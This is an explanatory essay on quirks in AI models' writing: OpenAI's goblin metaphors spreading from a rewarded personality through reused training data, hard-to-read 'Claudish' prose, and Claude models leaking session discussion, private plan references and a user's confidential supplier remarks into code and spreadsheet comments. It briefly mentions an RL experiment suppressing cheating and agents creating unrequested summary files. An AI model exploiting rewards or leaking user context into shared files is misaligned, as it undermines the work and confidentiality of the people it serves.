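At the fourth step, the habit can become separated from the Nerdy personality. The reward depended on the Nerdy prompt, but SFT trains a model to imitate everything in an example answer, including a goblin metaphor. If developers stored an answer without its original prompt, the training example wouldn't show that the answer was written in the Nerdy personality. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened.

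OpenAI's evidence for the loop is a search of GPT-5.5's SFT data, which found "many" examples with goblins and gremlins. The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI didn't give a count or compare models trained with and without those examples, so we don't know how much the loop contributed.

The fifth step probably depends on the first. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* suggests that SFT on reused examples would pass on a habit at roughly its existing strength, so the habit would keep growing only if something rewarded it again. Preference data could also strengthen the habit, since OpenAI says outputs are reused there too.

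### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This removed the personality's prompt but did not change the model's weights. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training examples containing creature words, which could only help models trained afterwards.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Arena also saw the creature words from GPT-5.5 in traffic from its own leaderboard. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post, quotes a message in which Arena said it had no instruction against gremlins on its side. Since there was no Nerdy prompt to trigger the words, GPT-5.5 must have acquired the habit in training, whatever the exact route.

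Deliberate attempts to elicit goblins often failed. The same LessWrong post describes about an hour of small tests, with ten attempts at each. Asked for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times, and ten openings about fantasy and adventure also produced no goblins. The post concludes that the goblins were probably not an artefact of training on human feedback. But naming an animal on request is a different task from choosing a metaphor in a long explanation, and ten short answers can easily miss a tic that irritates a daily user. One reader of the post, who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour, did get a goblin. After the reader commented on it approvingly, goblins appeared in every other turn of that conversation.

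OpenAI resorted to a prompt instruction to suppress the metaphors in Codex. Willison (2026) reproduces the line, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the line appears twice in the same prompt. The instruction leaves the underlying tendency in place, and OpenAI published a command that removes the line for users who want the goblin metaphors back.

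Filtering also requires someone to know which words to look for. Commenters in the Hacker News thread complained about models using "seam" and "wired" when discussing code. "Seam" is an established term in software engineering, so a filter would have to tell good uses from bad ones, as with the frogs.

Zhao and colleagues tried to contain a habit without using a list of words. While training models to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", they added a penalty for any change in how the model answered with no system prompt. The penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 percent in one model and from 50.5 to 6.1 percent in the other, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. In their RL experiment, a similar penalty cut cheating to at most 0.2 percent under all four prompts, including the one used in training. Suppressing a behavior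 under every prompt is ideal when the behavior is cheating, but a company that wanted to keep a playful personality would need to check that the penalty didn't remove the playfulness as well.

It is unclear whether later GPT models still have the habit. OpenAI's figures stop at GPT-5.5, and there seem to be no public counts for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. Models trained on filtered data without the old reward should mention fewer goblins. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), updated GPT-5.6 models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026. Two weeks later, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* described a new quirk, unprompted swearing, which the writer, some colleagues and people in two Reddit threads had noticed. These reports are anecdotal, and nothing links the swearing to the Nerdy reward.

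### Goblins in Codex messages and in code comments

OpenAI published little evidence about Codex. During early testing of GPT-5.5 in Codex, employees immediately noticed what the company called an odd affinity for goblin metaphors. OpenAI added the line to the prompt, remarking that Codex is "quite nerdy". It did not publish how often the metaphors appeared in Codex, or any counts for code comments.

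Gizmodo reported that Barron Roth, a Google engineer, searched logs of chats with agents running in OpenClaw, a tool that lets a model operate a computer, and found "goblin" in messages to the user. Vaughan cites this article for the claim that on 28 April 2026 Roth noticed Codex putting "goblin" into code comments, variable names and explanatory text, but the article doesn't mention comments or variable names. Gizmodo's reporter also remarked that GPT-5.5 seemed to use "goblin" in place of a word like "thingy". Vaughan describes this as a habit of writing "goblin" for "thingy" in code comments.

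Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, replied to Roth that "this is indeed one of the reasons", which gives some confirmation, but only of what Roth had posted. *OpenAI Really Wants Codex to Shut Up About Goblins* quotes another user, who found that the model couldn't stop calling bugs gremlins and goblins. That is also about how the model talks. The position of OpenAI's line fits this reading, because in the passage Gizmodo quotes, it directly follows a rule on the tone of the final answer. Goblins may well have appeared in some code comments, but no first-hand source supports the claim that they did.

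The case is still good evidence for the first of the four routes, transfer during training. Mentions rose outside the personality whose reward favoured them, persisted in a model that never offered that personality, and appeared in a programming tool. But Codex's messages to developers are still conversation, and the habit might not spread to the text inside source files. Models are trained on a great deal of human code and may have learnt a separate, drier style for comments. OpenAI has also discouraged needless comments in Codex. According to Willison (2025), its prompt for GPT-5-Codex, an earlier model, called for succinct comments where the code was not self-explanatory and ruled out ones like "Assigns the value to the variable".

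Even an actual use of the word "goblin" in a code comment could have carried over from earlier in the session (the second route), if the model had just called a bug a goblin in its messages.

A direct test would be easy because "goblin" is so rare in code outside games. Someone could give GPT-5.5 a few thousand programming tasks, each in a fresh session with OpenAI's line removed, and count uses of "goblin" per thousand words, separately for messages and comments. Running the same tasks on a model from before GPT-5.1 would provide a baseline. "Gremlin" would be less useful, since engineers blamed gremlins for mysterious faults long before language models existed.

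## AI prose that became harder to read in 2026

In 2026 many users complained that they couldn't follow what their chatbots and coding agents were telling them. People nicknamed the style "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models, although other coding agents write this way too. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a Claudish translator, describes the style in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* as very short statements that squeeze complicated relationships into technical terms. Typical terms are "gated on" (one thing has to wait for another) and "load-bearing" (other things depend on it). Both come from existing technical fields, but Claude uses such terms unusually often.

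Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, give an example that Claude Opus 5 wrote while fixing bugs:

> Every behavioral test was verified red against the original

In plainer English, this means "I ran every test of the program's behaviour on the original code. Each one failed, which shows that the tests can detect the bugs." Programmers call a failing test "red" because testing tools often show failures in that colour. The reader has to know this and work out why failure is the desired result here.

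The plain version is easier to read but longer, with 24 words to the original's 9. *Dense* prose leaves the reader to supply too much. This is a different defect from verbosity, though a long reply can also consist of dense sentences. Opus 5 wrote the nine-word sentence, and according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its default replies can run long and lowering its effort setting doesn't reliably shorten them.

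Simple readability formulas can conflate the two defects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal questions in Spanish, models that wrote denser prose seemed at first to be right more often. But the formulas depend mostly on sentence length, and the link disappeared once the analysis controlled for length. The models' prose was only slightly denser than the human experts' prose, so the complaint may not apply equally to every kind of text.

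### Features that make sentences hard

Clark and colleagues counted grammatical features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. They studied nine leading or nearly leading models: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5; GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; and the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. They also included five small open models from the Llama and Olmo families for comparison.

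Each of the nine models held ten casual conversations, looked for bugs in five GitHub projects and wrote 70 school essays. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user in the conversations and the code's owner in the bug hunts.

| Feature | Example | Why it can be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" (Kimi K2.5) | No word marks where the clause begins |
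| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" (Fable 5) | The reader first takes the word for a noun |
| Verb that normally needs a living subject | "A song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy into a calendar item" (GPT-5.6 Terra) | The reader expects a person or an animal |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" (Sonnet 5) | The reader must work out which nouns belong together |
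| Long distance between related words | "guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches" (Sonnet 5) | The reader must remember the guitar until the verb arrives |
| Word pair absent from a large reference collection | The "verified red" sentence (Opus 5) | The reader can't predict the next word |

They also measured how well a simple statistical model could predict each word from the two before it. Because related words tend to be farther apart in long sentences, they adjusted the distances between them as if every writer had used the same mix of sentence lengths.

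All nine models used rare word sequences more often than human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe living things. Most also put more distance between grammatically related words, stacked more nouns together and, in conversation, used more object relative clauses without "that" (as in "the book I read").

Clark and colleagues compared the models' writing with film and television subtitles for conversation, StackExchange posts for coding, and 2,934 highly rated essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. But they didn't score the subtitles or the StackExchange posts for "living" verbs, and they used those same texts to define which word sequences were rare. The two findings that hold for all nine models therefore rest on the school essays. Adult essayists might use more metaphors and unusual phrases than schoolchildren do.

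The lack of a human baseline matters most for coding. One of the paper's examples is a function that "swallows" an error, but programmers have long used that verb for code that hides an error. Without a count of how often human programmers use such words, it's hard to tell a model's mannerism from ordinary jargon.

The second comparison doesn't require a matching human text. Clark and colleagues used a translation model to translate every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which should keep roughly the same meaning but change the words. If stacked nouns, for example, become rarer after translation, the original writer could have expressed the same content without them.

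For almost all nine models, the round trip removed many rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, "living" verbs and object relatives without "that". Object relatives with "that" became more common, so the models seem to tend to omit the word. Stacked nouns and long distances also decreased in chat and coding, but hardly at all in the essays.

Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, whoever wrote the original, so some of this change would have happened anyway. The small models provide a partial check. The Llama models and the untuned Olmo model showed little or no change in rare sequences, so translation alone doesn't account for the result. Within the Olmo family, the effect grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned one, and grew again in Olmo Think, which was about level with the leading models. Olmo Think writes reasoning text, so this pattern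 points towards training for reasoning, but the stage responsible is unclear because the model's post-training differed as a whole.

The trend can reverse. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons across the three kinds of writing, and the 95 percent confidence intervals didn't overlap in eight of them. Clark and colleagues show most of their other effect sizes only in charts.

This study measures likely causes of difficulty, not difficulty itself, because nobody timed readers or tested their understanding. It also covers only the models' messages. Clark and colleagues removed code blocks before the analysis. They saved every change the models made to the five projects but didn't analyse that text, so it is unknown whether the code comments were as dense as the messages.

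### A small model that learnt to save words

Clark and colleagues suspect that AI prose became harder to read because companies changed what they reward. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can score an answer without a human having to understand it. If space is also limited, a model benefits from packing more into fewer words.

They tested part of this idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small open model. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Most events had two correct wordings that differed by one token, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". The training method was GRPO with the correction by Liu and colleagues, so it had no built-in preference for long wrong answers. The reward was

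$$R = \text{correct} \times \text{well formed} - \lambda \times \text{number of tokens}$$

where the first two terms are 0 or 1 and λ is the penalty per token. With λ = 0.01, a correct sentence of ten tokens scores 0.90 and one of eleven scores 0.89. That difference looks trivial. But once every answer in a group is correct and well formed, only length separates their scores, so the model has nothing else to learn from.

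The KL penalty limits how far this goes. In theory, training should settle at the point where

$$\ln(\text{odds of the short wording after}) = \ln(\text{odds before}) + \frac{\lambda \Delta}{\beta}$$

Here Δ is the number of tokens that the short wording saves and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a model initially chooses the short wording 50 percent of the time, and that wording saves one token. With β = 0.04, the value in the experiment, the model should end up choosing it 56 percent of the time at λ = 0.01, 68 percent at λ = 0.03 and 92 percent at λ = 0.1. Without a KL penalty, the preference can keep growing for as long as training continues.

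The experiment broadly followed this pattern. With the KL penalty, the preference for short wordings rose gradually as λ increased. Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the models drop "that" more than 98 percent of the time in both trained constructions where the word was optional. Human writers, by contrast, are more likely to keep "that" when the next words are hard to predict.

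The preference also spread to constructions not used in training, as the models began to drop "that" after "sure" and "so". Of four less similar constructions, only one changed ("the old house's roof" in place of "the roof of the old house"), and only without the KL penalty. In two of the other three, the shorter form would usually have saved two tokens, twice as many as dropping "that".

The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar when nobody has asked for terse prose. It doesn't show that this happened to Claude or GPT, whose makers don't publish their training rewards in enough detail to tell. Some companies do penalise length, but the effect depends on the form of the penalty. *Magistral* (2025), on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes a penalty that starts when a response nears the maximum length, which probably wouldn't make the model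 drop a "that" from a short answer. The experiment also didn't test noun stacks, invented verbs or metaphors, which are the more striking features of Claudish.

### Counting "not X but Y"

Epanorthosis, or correcting oneself for emphasis, adds words, as in "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change." In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Federico Boggia counted it in English texts by people and by three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). A program searched for "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence form "Not X. Y". The table gives the rate per 10,000 words.

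| Kind of writing | Humans | Claude | Claude ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Claude used the figure more often than humans did in speeches and less often in informal answers. Only these two differences were statistically significant, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for seven comparisons. The excess in speeches came from Sonnet and Opus, while Haiku matched the human rate. The baseline for speeches is rather old, since the human speakers included Jefferson, Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt.

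The counting program is a bigger problem. Boggia and a second annotator checked an Italian version by hand. Of the passages it flagged, 82 percent of those in model-written text contained the figure, but only 17 percent of those in human text did, because people mostly use the same words for plain contrasts. If the English program makes mistakes at the same rates, the corrected numbers for speeches would be about 2.5 for humans and 27 for Claude, an elevenfold difference. For informal answers they would be about 1.4 for humans and 1.1 for Claude, and the underuse would almost vanish. This is only a rough calculation, since nobody has checked the English version and the Italian check covered only 26 model-written passages.

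Boggia then tried to reduce the habit in Italian speeches, advertising copy and essays. Human writers showed it about 12 to 14 times per 10,000 words in these genres, though the sample was narrow.

| Remedy | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction to Claude, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction to Claude, essays | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction to Claude, advertising | 32.3 | 16.8 |
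| Keeping the best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| SFT on plain examples (Qwen, 7 billion parameters) | 75.4 | 1.7 |
| DPO on pairs of emphatic and plain examples | 60.3 | 68.9 |

The instruction brought speeches and essays close to the human rate, but its effect on advertising wasn't statistically significant. SFT and rewriting almost eliminated the figure, which is too much if the aim is to write as people do. The SFT weights were stored in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights whose strength a user can adjust. At three-quarters strength, essays had a rate of 12.3, about the human level. But at one-quarter strength, the rate in advertising rose from 68.5 to 96.0, so the strength needs testing for each kind of text.

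DPO failed even though the model learnt to rank the training pairs correctly. The comparison with SFT isn't quite fair, because the DPO run used fewer examples and a smaller adapter. Boggia also didn't measure whether any of the remedies changed the text's meaning.

### Fewer em dashes, more "rather than"

A much larger count comes from Graphite, a marketing firm that sells search optimisation. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compares 10,000 human articles with 90,000 written by nine models on the same topics. It divides each model's rate for a word or phrase by the human rate. Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject, but it has published the articles and counts, so others can check them.

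GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88 percent less often than people did before ChatGPT. It also used well-known signs of machine writing, such as "delve" and "landscape", 29 percent less often than human writers. But it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often.

Druck's low count of em dashes seems to contradict Roongta and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and different kinds of human text. Roongta and colleagues included emails and tweets, while Druck used articles, and the human rate of em dashes evidently depends a great deal on whose writing is counted.

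Druck's figure for corrective phrases covers more than epanorthosis, because "rather than" often marks a plain contrast. This may partly explain why the figure is so much higher than Boggia's result for journalism. Another reason may be that GPT-6 Astra and Claude write differently. Druck found that 65 percent of the overused words and phrases were specific to one family of models. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as people did.

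Reducing one habit is therefore little evidence that a model has reduced the others. Developers can easily count and discourage em dashes because each is a single character, but a correction can take dozens of forms. Druck found around 3,700 overused expressions in GPT-6 Astra, slightly more than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45 percent of the overused expressions found across the two models appeared in both.

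### Anthropic's advice against mannered prose

Anthropic acknowledges a similar trade-off in *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*. It says the model's writing has few stock phrases and little unexplained jargon but is sometimes denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. It gives no measurements. In *Vibe Check*, Parrott and Shipper (2026) called Fable 5 "slow and hard to understand" and found Fable 5.1 a clear improvement.

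Anthropic's suggested remedy is an instruction to avoid "mannered prose", defined as metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. An example is writing "a dial worth turning" instead of "a parameter worth varying". The instruction includes a reason, that metaphors bring in meanings the writer didn't choose, and a request to use the literal phrase whenever there is one. Anthropic says the single line "Please remove all mannered prose" also tends to work.

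This advice doesn't quite match the problem, because removing metaphors won't shorten sentences or add paragraph breaks. Old prompts that discourage formatting may make the density worse. Many developers wrote them because earlier Claude models overused bullet points and bold type. Fable 5.1 already formats less than those models, and Anthropic recommends deleting such instructions or replacing them with narrower ones.

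Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 2.5 times the human level on Druck's measure of mannered prose, based on 1,000 of the topics, while GPT-6 Astra scored 1.2 times the human level. Claude Opus 5's score was 19 percent higher than Opus 4's.

Anthropic no longer lists writing density among the things to watch for in its newest models. The topics in its *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* include final reports and progress updates but not density, and its summary of the Opus 5.5 guide doesn't mention density either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models clearer than earlier Fable and Mythos models. The counts by Clark and colleagues support an improvement in Opus 5.5, but the only evidence of one in Fable 5.2 so far is Anthropic's own report.

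### Compression, copying or tired readers

Pressure to save words is a good explanation for missing "that"s and stacked nouns, but a weaker one for mannered prose. Among Anthropic's examples, "a dial worth turning" is as long as "a parameter worth varying", and "this point earns its keep" is a word longer than "this point still matters". Epanorthosis fits this explanation even less well, because it adds words to correct a claim that nobody made. Preference training is a more likely source of these flourishes, if raters like confident and emphatic answers, though Boggia didn't test this. A model could easily have learnt compression from one kind of reward and flourishes from another.

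Training new models on text written by earlier ones could then preserve both. OpenAI found goblins in the examples it had prepared for GPT-5.5, and dense phrases could pass from one model to the next in the same way. The 45 percent overlap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra may come partly from such copying, but it could also come from similar training methods. Copying would not explain where a habit came from, or why Opus 5.5 became easier to read than Opus 5. No published experiment seems to have tested this explanation for dense prose.

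The third possibility is that readers have grown tired of familiar mannerisms. Someone who reads "load-bearing" ten times a day may understand it and still be annoyed by it. Tiredness can't explain the counts by Clark and colleagues, because a program produced them. But it could explain many of the complaints, since people who call a text "unreadable" don't always mean that they failed to understand it.

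Deng argues that familiarity also makes the style easier to understand, and that people who learn it can follow an agent's output immediately. Deng has even started to describe things as "byte-identical" in conversation. If density is the main problem, newcomers should read Claudish slowly and misunderstand it most often. If the main problem is fatigue, the heaviest users should complain most, even though they understand it best. Both could contribute, and measuring comprehension and irritation separately could show how much each does.

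## Reports of conversation and reasoning in Claude Opus 5's code comments

Clark and colleagues measured how Claude Opus 5 writes to its users, but not what it writes in their files. Most public evidence about its code comments comes from users. In a long discussion of the model on the forum Hacker News in August 2026, people repeatedly objected to the number of code comments and to their content. At least one programmer minded the comments more than the dense prose. After reading another user's examples, one person concluded that Claude was writing down its thought processes "and maybe parts of the conversation it had with you".

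### Four kinds of unwanted comment

The code below is fictional, but the comments resemble ones that users reported. Suppose a library has a program that emails people about overdue books. A user tells a coding agent that some borrowers get the same email twice in a day. The user and the agent discuss possible fixes, and the agent edits the program.

Here is a restating comment:

```python
# Send a reminder for each overdue loan
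for loan in overdue_loans:
    send_reminder(loan)
```

One Hacker News user described a function named `CollectFoos`, which takes a "sink" as its input, with the comment "Collect Foos and pass them to the requested sink". ("Foo" is a word that programmers use in place of a real name, so the user had evidently disguised the code.)

A change note for this edit might read:

```python
# Now skips anyone already emailed today (previously sent duplicates)
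if loan.last_reminder == today:
    continue
```

The user who reported the duplicates will understand this at once. A later reader would get more from "This job can run twice a day, but borrowers should get only one email". In the forum example, Claude noted that it had added a parameter "because we can no longer use the frob" ("frob" is another placeholder). Other users mentioned that when Claude reorganised a program, it left behind comments about how the code used to work.

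A reasoning note might bring up an idea from the exchange of messages:

```python
# A lock file would also stop the duplicates, but as discussed,
# checking the date is simpler.
```

A lock file is a common way to stop two copies of a program from running at once. This program doesn't have one, so a reader who missed the discussion may wonder why the comment mentions one. Users mostly described such comments without quoting them. One wrote that Claude adds explanations of "how we got here", which belong in the project's task list or in the message that version control stores with each edit.

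The last kind refers to a private note:

```python
# Loans under three days late are exempt (PLAN.md, decision 4)
if loan.days_late < 3:
    continue
```

If the agent wrote PLAN.md for its own use and nobody added it to the shared project, later readers can't look up decision 4. They learn that there was a reason for the exemption but not what it was. A Hacker News user described a data-loading function whose comment ended with "(INTERNAL_NOTES.md section 4)". Another user posted "No retry was added here per AC 37b in FEATURE.MD" without any context. That comment combines a private reference with a remark about code that doesn't exist.

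### Comments that depend on the session

Comments that restate the code could just as well come from tutorials as from conversation. The other three kinds are better evidence that conversation has affected the comments, because they rely on something outside the file, such as an earlier version, a rejected idea or a document that only the agent and its user have seen. One user's instructions tell Claude to test for this by asking whether the comment would still be true and useful a year later to someone who never saw the edit.

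Change notes are the weakest evidence of the three, because people write them too. *The comments that go into code* (2026), a Microsoft blog post by the Windows developer Raymond Chen, sorts real comments Chen found while reviewing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project, and doesn't mention AI. In one comment, the programmer reports checking every call to a function and finding only one that passed the wrong flag. Chen would put this in the pull request's description, where it reassures the reviewer. In the code it could mislead readers, because somebody may add another wrong call the next day.

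Some history belongs in the code. Chen rejects a comment saying that a component "will take advantage" of a new feature, because the future tense would keep suggesting that the component was still to come. But Chen accepts a comment saying that the feature was initially added for that component, because that remains true whatever happens later. Max Strini, a reader of the post, replied that AI coding tools, or at least Claude, are "incredibly bad about this" by default.

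References to other documents can also be useful. Chen approves of a comment that links to the description of a data format, and programmers sometimes ask agents for such references. The reference to INTERNAL_NOTES.md is a problem because the reader can't open the file. If someone later adds it to the project, the comment becomes useful.

Reasoning notes, especially those with phrases like "as discussed", are the clearest remaining sign of material from the session. They could have come from the conversation or from reasoning text written into the output, two of the routes described earlier. The transcript would show whether the user had suggested the lock file, but an idea that came up only in the model's reasoning would be harder for an outsider to trace, because Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* offers developers at most a summary of the reasoning. The model might also have come up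 with the comparison while writing the comment.

Anthropic documents one way that internal text can appear in Opus 5's replies. When a developer turns thinking off, the model occasionally includes the tags that normally enclose its reasoning in the visible answer, and telling it not to think makes this more common. It may also write out a command as text without running it. In an agent's session, that text stays in the history and affects later replies. But thinking is on by default, and Anthropic describes this fault in replies rather than source files, so it probably doesn't explain most of the comments.

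Several Hacker News users reported a related confusion in conversation, where Claude referred to something as if they had already discussed it. It had apparently come up only in the model's reasoning or in an exchange with a *subagent*, a second copy of the model that handles part of the task. If this happens while the model is editing a file, it could write a comment that says "as discussed" about a discussion the user never had. None of the users posted a transcript that would confirm their account.

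The content of such a comment comes from the session, but training may explain why the model put it in a comment. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 readily announces what it is about to do, and it narrates corrections to its own earlier statements more than previous models did. A change note is a similar remark placed in a file. One habit could plausibly produce both, though nobody seems to have tested whether reducing the narration also reduces the change notes.

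### Spreadsheets, summary files and change descriptions

The habit may not be specific to programming. One Hacker News user reported that Claude also puts comments into Excel sheets, with the two slashes that mark a comment in many programming languages. Excel does not treat the slashes as comment markers, so anyone who opens the sheet sees the remark as ordinary text.

The user illustrated the risk with a company that is considering replacing a supplier. The user tells Claude that the supplier is critical and that a better price is under negotiation. Claude then records this in a comment next to the cost, so the company has to keep the spreadsheet from the supplier. This is a single report, and it isn't clear whether this exact case happened, but a leaked comment here could cost money, whereas most of those in source code only waste the reader's time.

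Claude models also create files that nobody requested. In *Why Does Claude in Cursor Keep Creating Markdown “Work Summary” Files?*, a thread on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, a user reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept producing files with names like FINAL_REPORT_SUMMARY.md until the user stopped it by hand. A reply calls this a known issue with Claude models and recommends a rule telling the agent to summarize briefly in the chat instead. These files resemble misplaced chat messages more than documentation, since they report on work the agent has just finished.

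In July 2026 the software engineer Kenton Varda banned a whole team from using AI to write change descriptions, which would seem to be the right place for much of this material. The ban covered pull request descriptions, commit messages and bug reports. Willison (2026) quotes Varda as saying that the AI-written ones were "worse than useless" for reviewing code, because they gave details that anyone could see in the code and left out the broader account of what it was doing. Varda didn't say which models the team used.

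Users complain about comments that contain history, which belongs in the description of a change. Varda complains about descriptions that restate the code, and a Hacker News user reported descriptions for colleagues that make sense only to someone who followed the session. Each fault comes from a wrong assumption about what the reader can see. Someone reviewing a change has the code but not the conversation, so they need the context that the code doesn't show.

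### Complaints from 2025

Unwanted comments were a familiar annoyance before Opus 5. In *Gemini as a Code Helper*, a 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, the user original.mozrin had told Google's Gemini three times in one set of instructions to write no comments. Gemini still produced lines like this one, which gives each row of a database table its own number:

```php
$table->id(); // Standard auto-incrementing primary key
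```

The comment might help somebody on their first day with Laravel, the PHP framework. Original.mozrin used Gemini to generate several hundred lines of routine code at a time, and estimated that about 30 percent of the exchanges were reminders about how to format the output. Someone from support asked for the model version and the full prompt. The thread contains no answer, so we don't know which Gemini model this was.

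*Cursor ignores my user and project rules around code comments*, also from 2025, concerns Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Some of the comments in the code that the user pasted are restating comments, such as "Helper method to determine color" above a function called `colorForDistractionLevel`. But the user's list of unwanted comments also includes "Updated initializer with DI", which is a change note. (DI, or dependency injection, is a way of supplying an object with the things it needs.)

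One comment in that thread, "Add to protocol", appears above a fragment of a protocol, which in the programming language Swift lists the functions that a type must provide. The fragment also contains the line "... existing methods" in place of code already in the file. Together, the two lines read like directions to the person or program that will merge the fragment into the project. The post doesn't show whether the directions ended up in the saved file.

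A comment like that is helpful in a chat window, where the code is part of a message to the person who asked for it, who can see from "add this to the protocol" where it goes. A model trained on many such exchanges could learn to address the user in comments, and keep doing so when it edits files directly. This kind of transfer during training is only a hypothesis.

The same Cursor user had written long rules about good comments, which told the model to explain the reasoning behind code, refer to related tickets and documents, and record the rationale for decisions that others might not see. This advice is sensible for a person, but a model that follows it without considering who will read the file could easily produce reasoning notes and references to private plans. Some of these comments may therefore come from people's instructions.

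Restating comments are therefore neither new nor unique to Anthropic's models. OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5-Codex, also from 2025, ruled them out too. References to private notes seem more recent, but that may have more to do with how people now use models than with Opus 5 itself. An agent that works for hours, keeps notes and divides tasks among subagents has plenty of material that could leak into comments, while a model that answers one question in a chat window has no plan file to cite.

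### A taxonomy of narrating comments

The most detailed published account of unwanted comments deals only with the restating kind. *Narrating Comments*, an entry in an online taxonomy of patterns in AI-written code, distinguishes six forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Comment above a routine line | "Generate salt" above `salt = os.urandom(16)` |
| Numbered steps | "Step 1: Load data" |
| Function description that repeats the name | "Handle an incoming event" for `handle_event` |
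| Class description that repeats the name | "Represents a player's input" for `PlayerInput` |
| Parameter description that repeats the name | "The path to the file" for `path` |
| Banner that divides a file into sections | "Event dispatch" |

Its main example is a function that encrypts a file and begins the output with two random values, the IV and the salt, which a program needs to decrypt the rest. The original comment, "Save IV to file", doesn't mention the salt or explain why the values come first. An improved version explains that they are there so the decrypting program can recover them, and it drops most of the other comments.

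The entry argues that a reader who meets enough empty comments learns to skip all comments, and so misses the one that matters. This is plausible, but the entry offers no measurements to support it. Its exceptions include legal notices, warnings, the names of unfamiliar algorithms and full descriptions of functions that outsiders will use.

The evidence comes from three public issues on GitHub, a code-sharing site where projects track faults and planned work. In each, someone had audited a project's code comments against a style guide. The guides were one project's own instructions for its coding agent, guidelines from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and *Clean Code*, a 2008 programming book. The taxonomy's detailed notes on the issues are not public.

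This way of collecting examples is useful for finding the forms these comments take, but it is a poor basis for comparing AI with people because all three projects were included after somebody had objected to their comments. The evidence that AI wrote the code is weakest for the encryption project, which supplies the main example. The entry acknowledges that people write such comments too and claims that AI writes them more densely and uniformly, but it gives no counts. The pattern is well known, as the entry infers from the agreement between the three style guides, but the criticism in the 2008 book can only have been about comments written by people.

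*Narrating Comments* also lists tutorials and other teaching material as a cause. This explanation fits all six forms, since none of them requires knowledge of a conversation, but it leaves open where the other kinds of comment come from.

### Anthropic's guidance and newer models

Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, which warns that without guidance the model may write comments that narrate what the next line does, especially at higher effort settings. The same sentence mentions long explanations of causes, surveys of options the model won't pursue and heavily structured pull request descriptions. Anthropic thus treats wordy comments and wordy messages as one tendency, and says that a short request for brevity works as well as listing each habit. Many users of Opus 5 disagree about how well such requests work.

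For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic suggests an instruction to comment only where the logic isn't self-evident and to add no comments to code that the model hasn't changed. Neither this instruction nor the Fable 5 warning mentions comments that repeat the conversation or refer to private notes. The guide to Opus 5 gives no specific advice on code comments, although it warns that the reports and summaries the model saves to disk are often longer than those of earlier models.

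It is unclear whether Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 still have the habit. Anthropic doesn't mention comments in its summaries of how they differ from earlier models, but it doesn't mention them in its summary for Opus 5 either, so the omission is weak evidence either way. No detailed public reports seem to exist about comments from either model.

### What users' reports can establish

The reports from 2025 and 2026 are good evidence that unwanted comments occur and take several forms, because different people independently describe the same kinds and some paste the comments themselves. One genuine example is enough to show that a model can refer to its private notes in shared code.

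These reports don't show how common the problem is, because annoyed people are more likely to post. If a million people use an agent and it leaves a reasoning note for one in a thousand of them, a thousand people could truthfully complain. In the Hacker News discussion, one user has little trouble with Claude's comments, and another finds that DeepSeek doesn't comment too much. We can't tell how typical any of these reports are.

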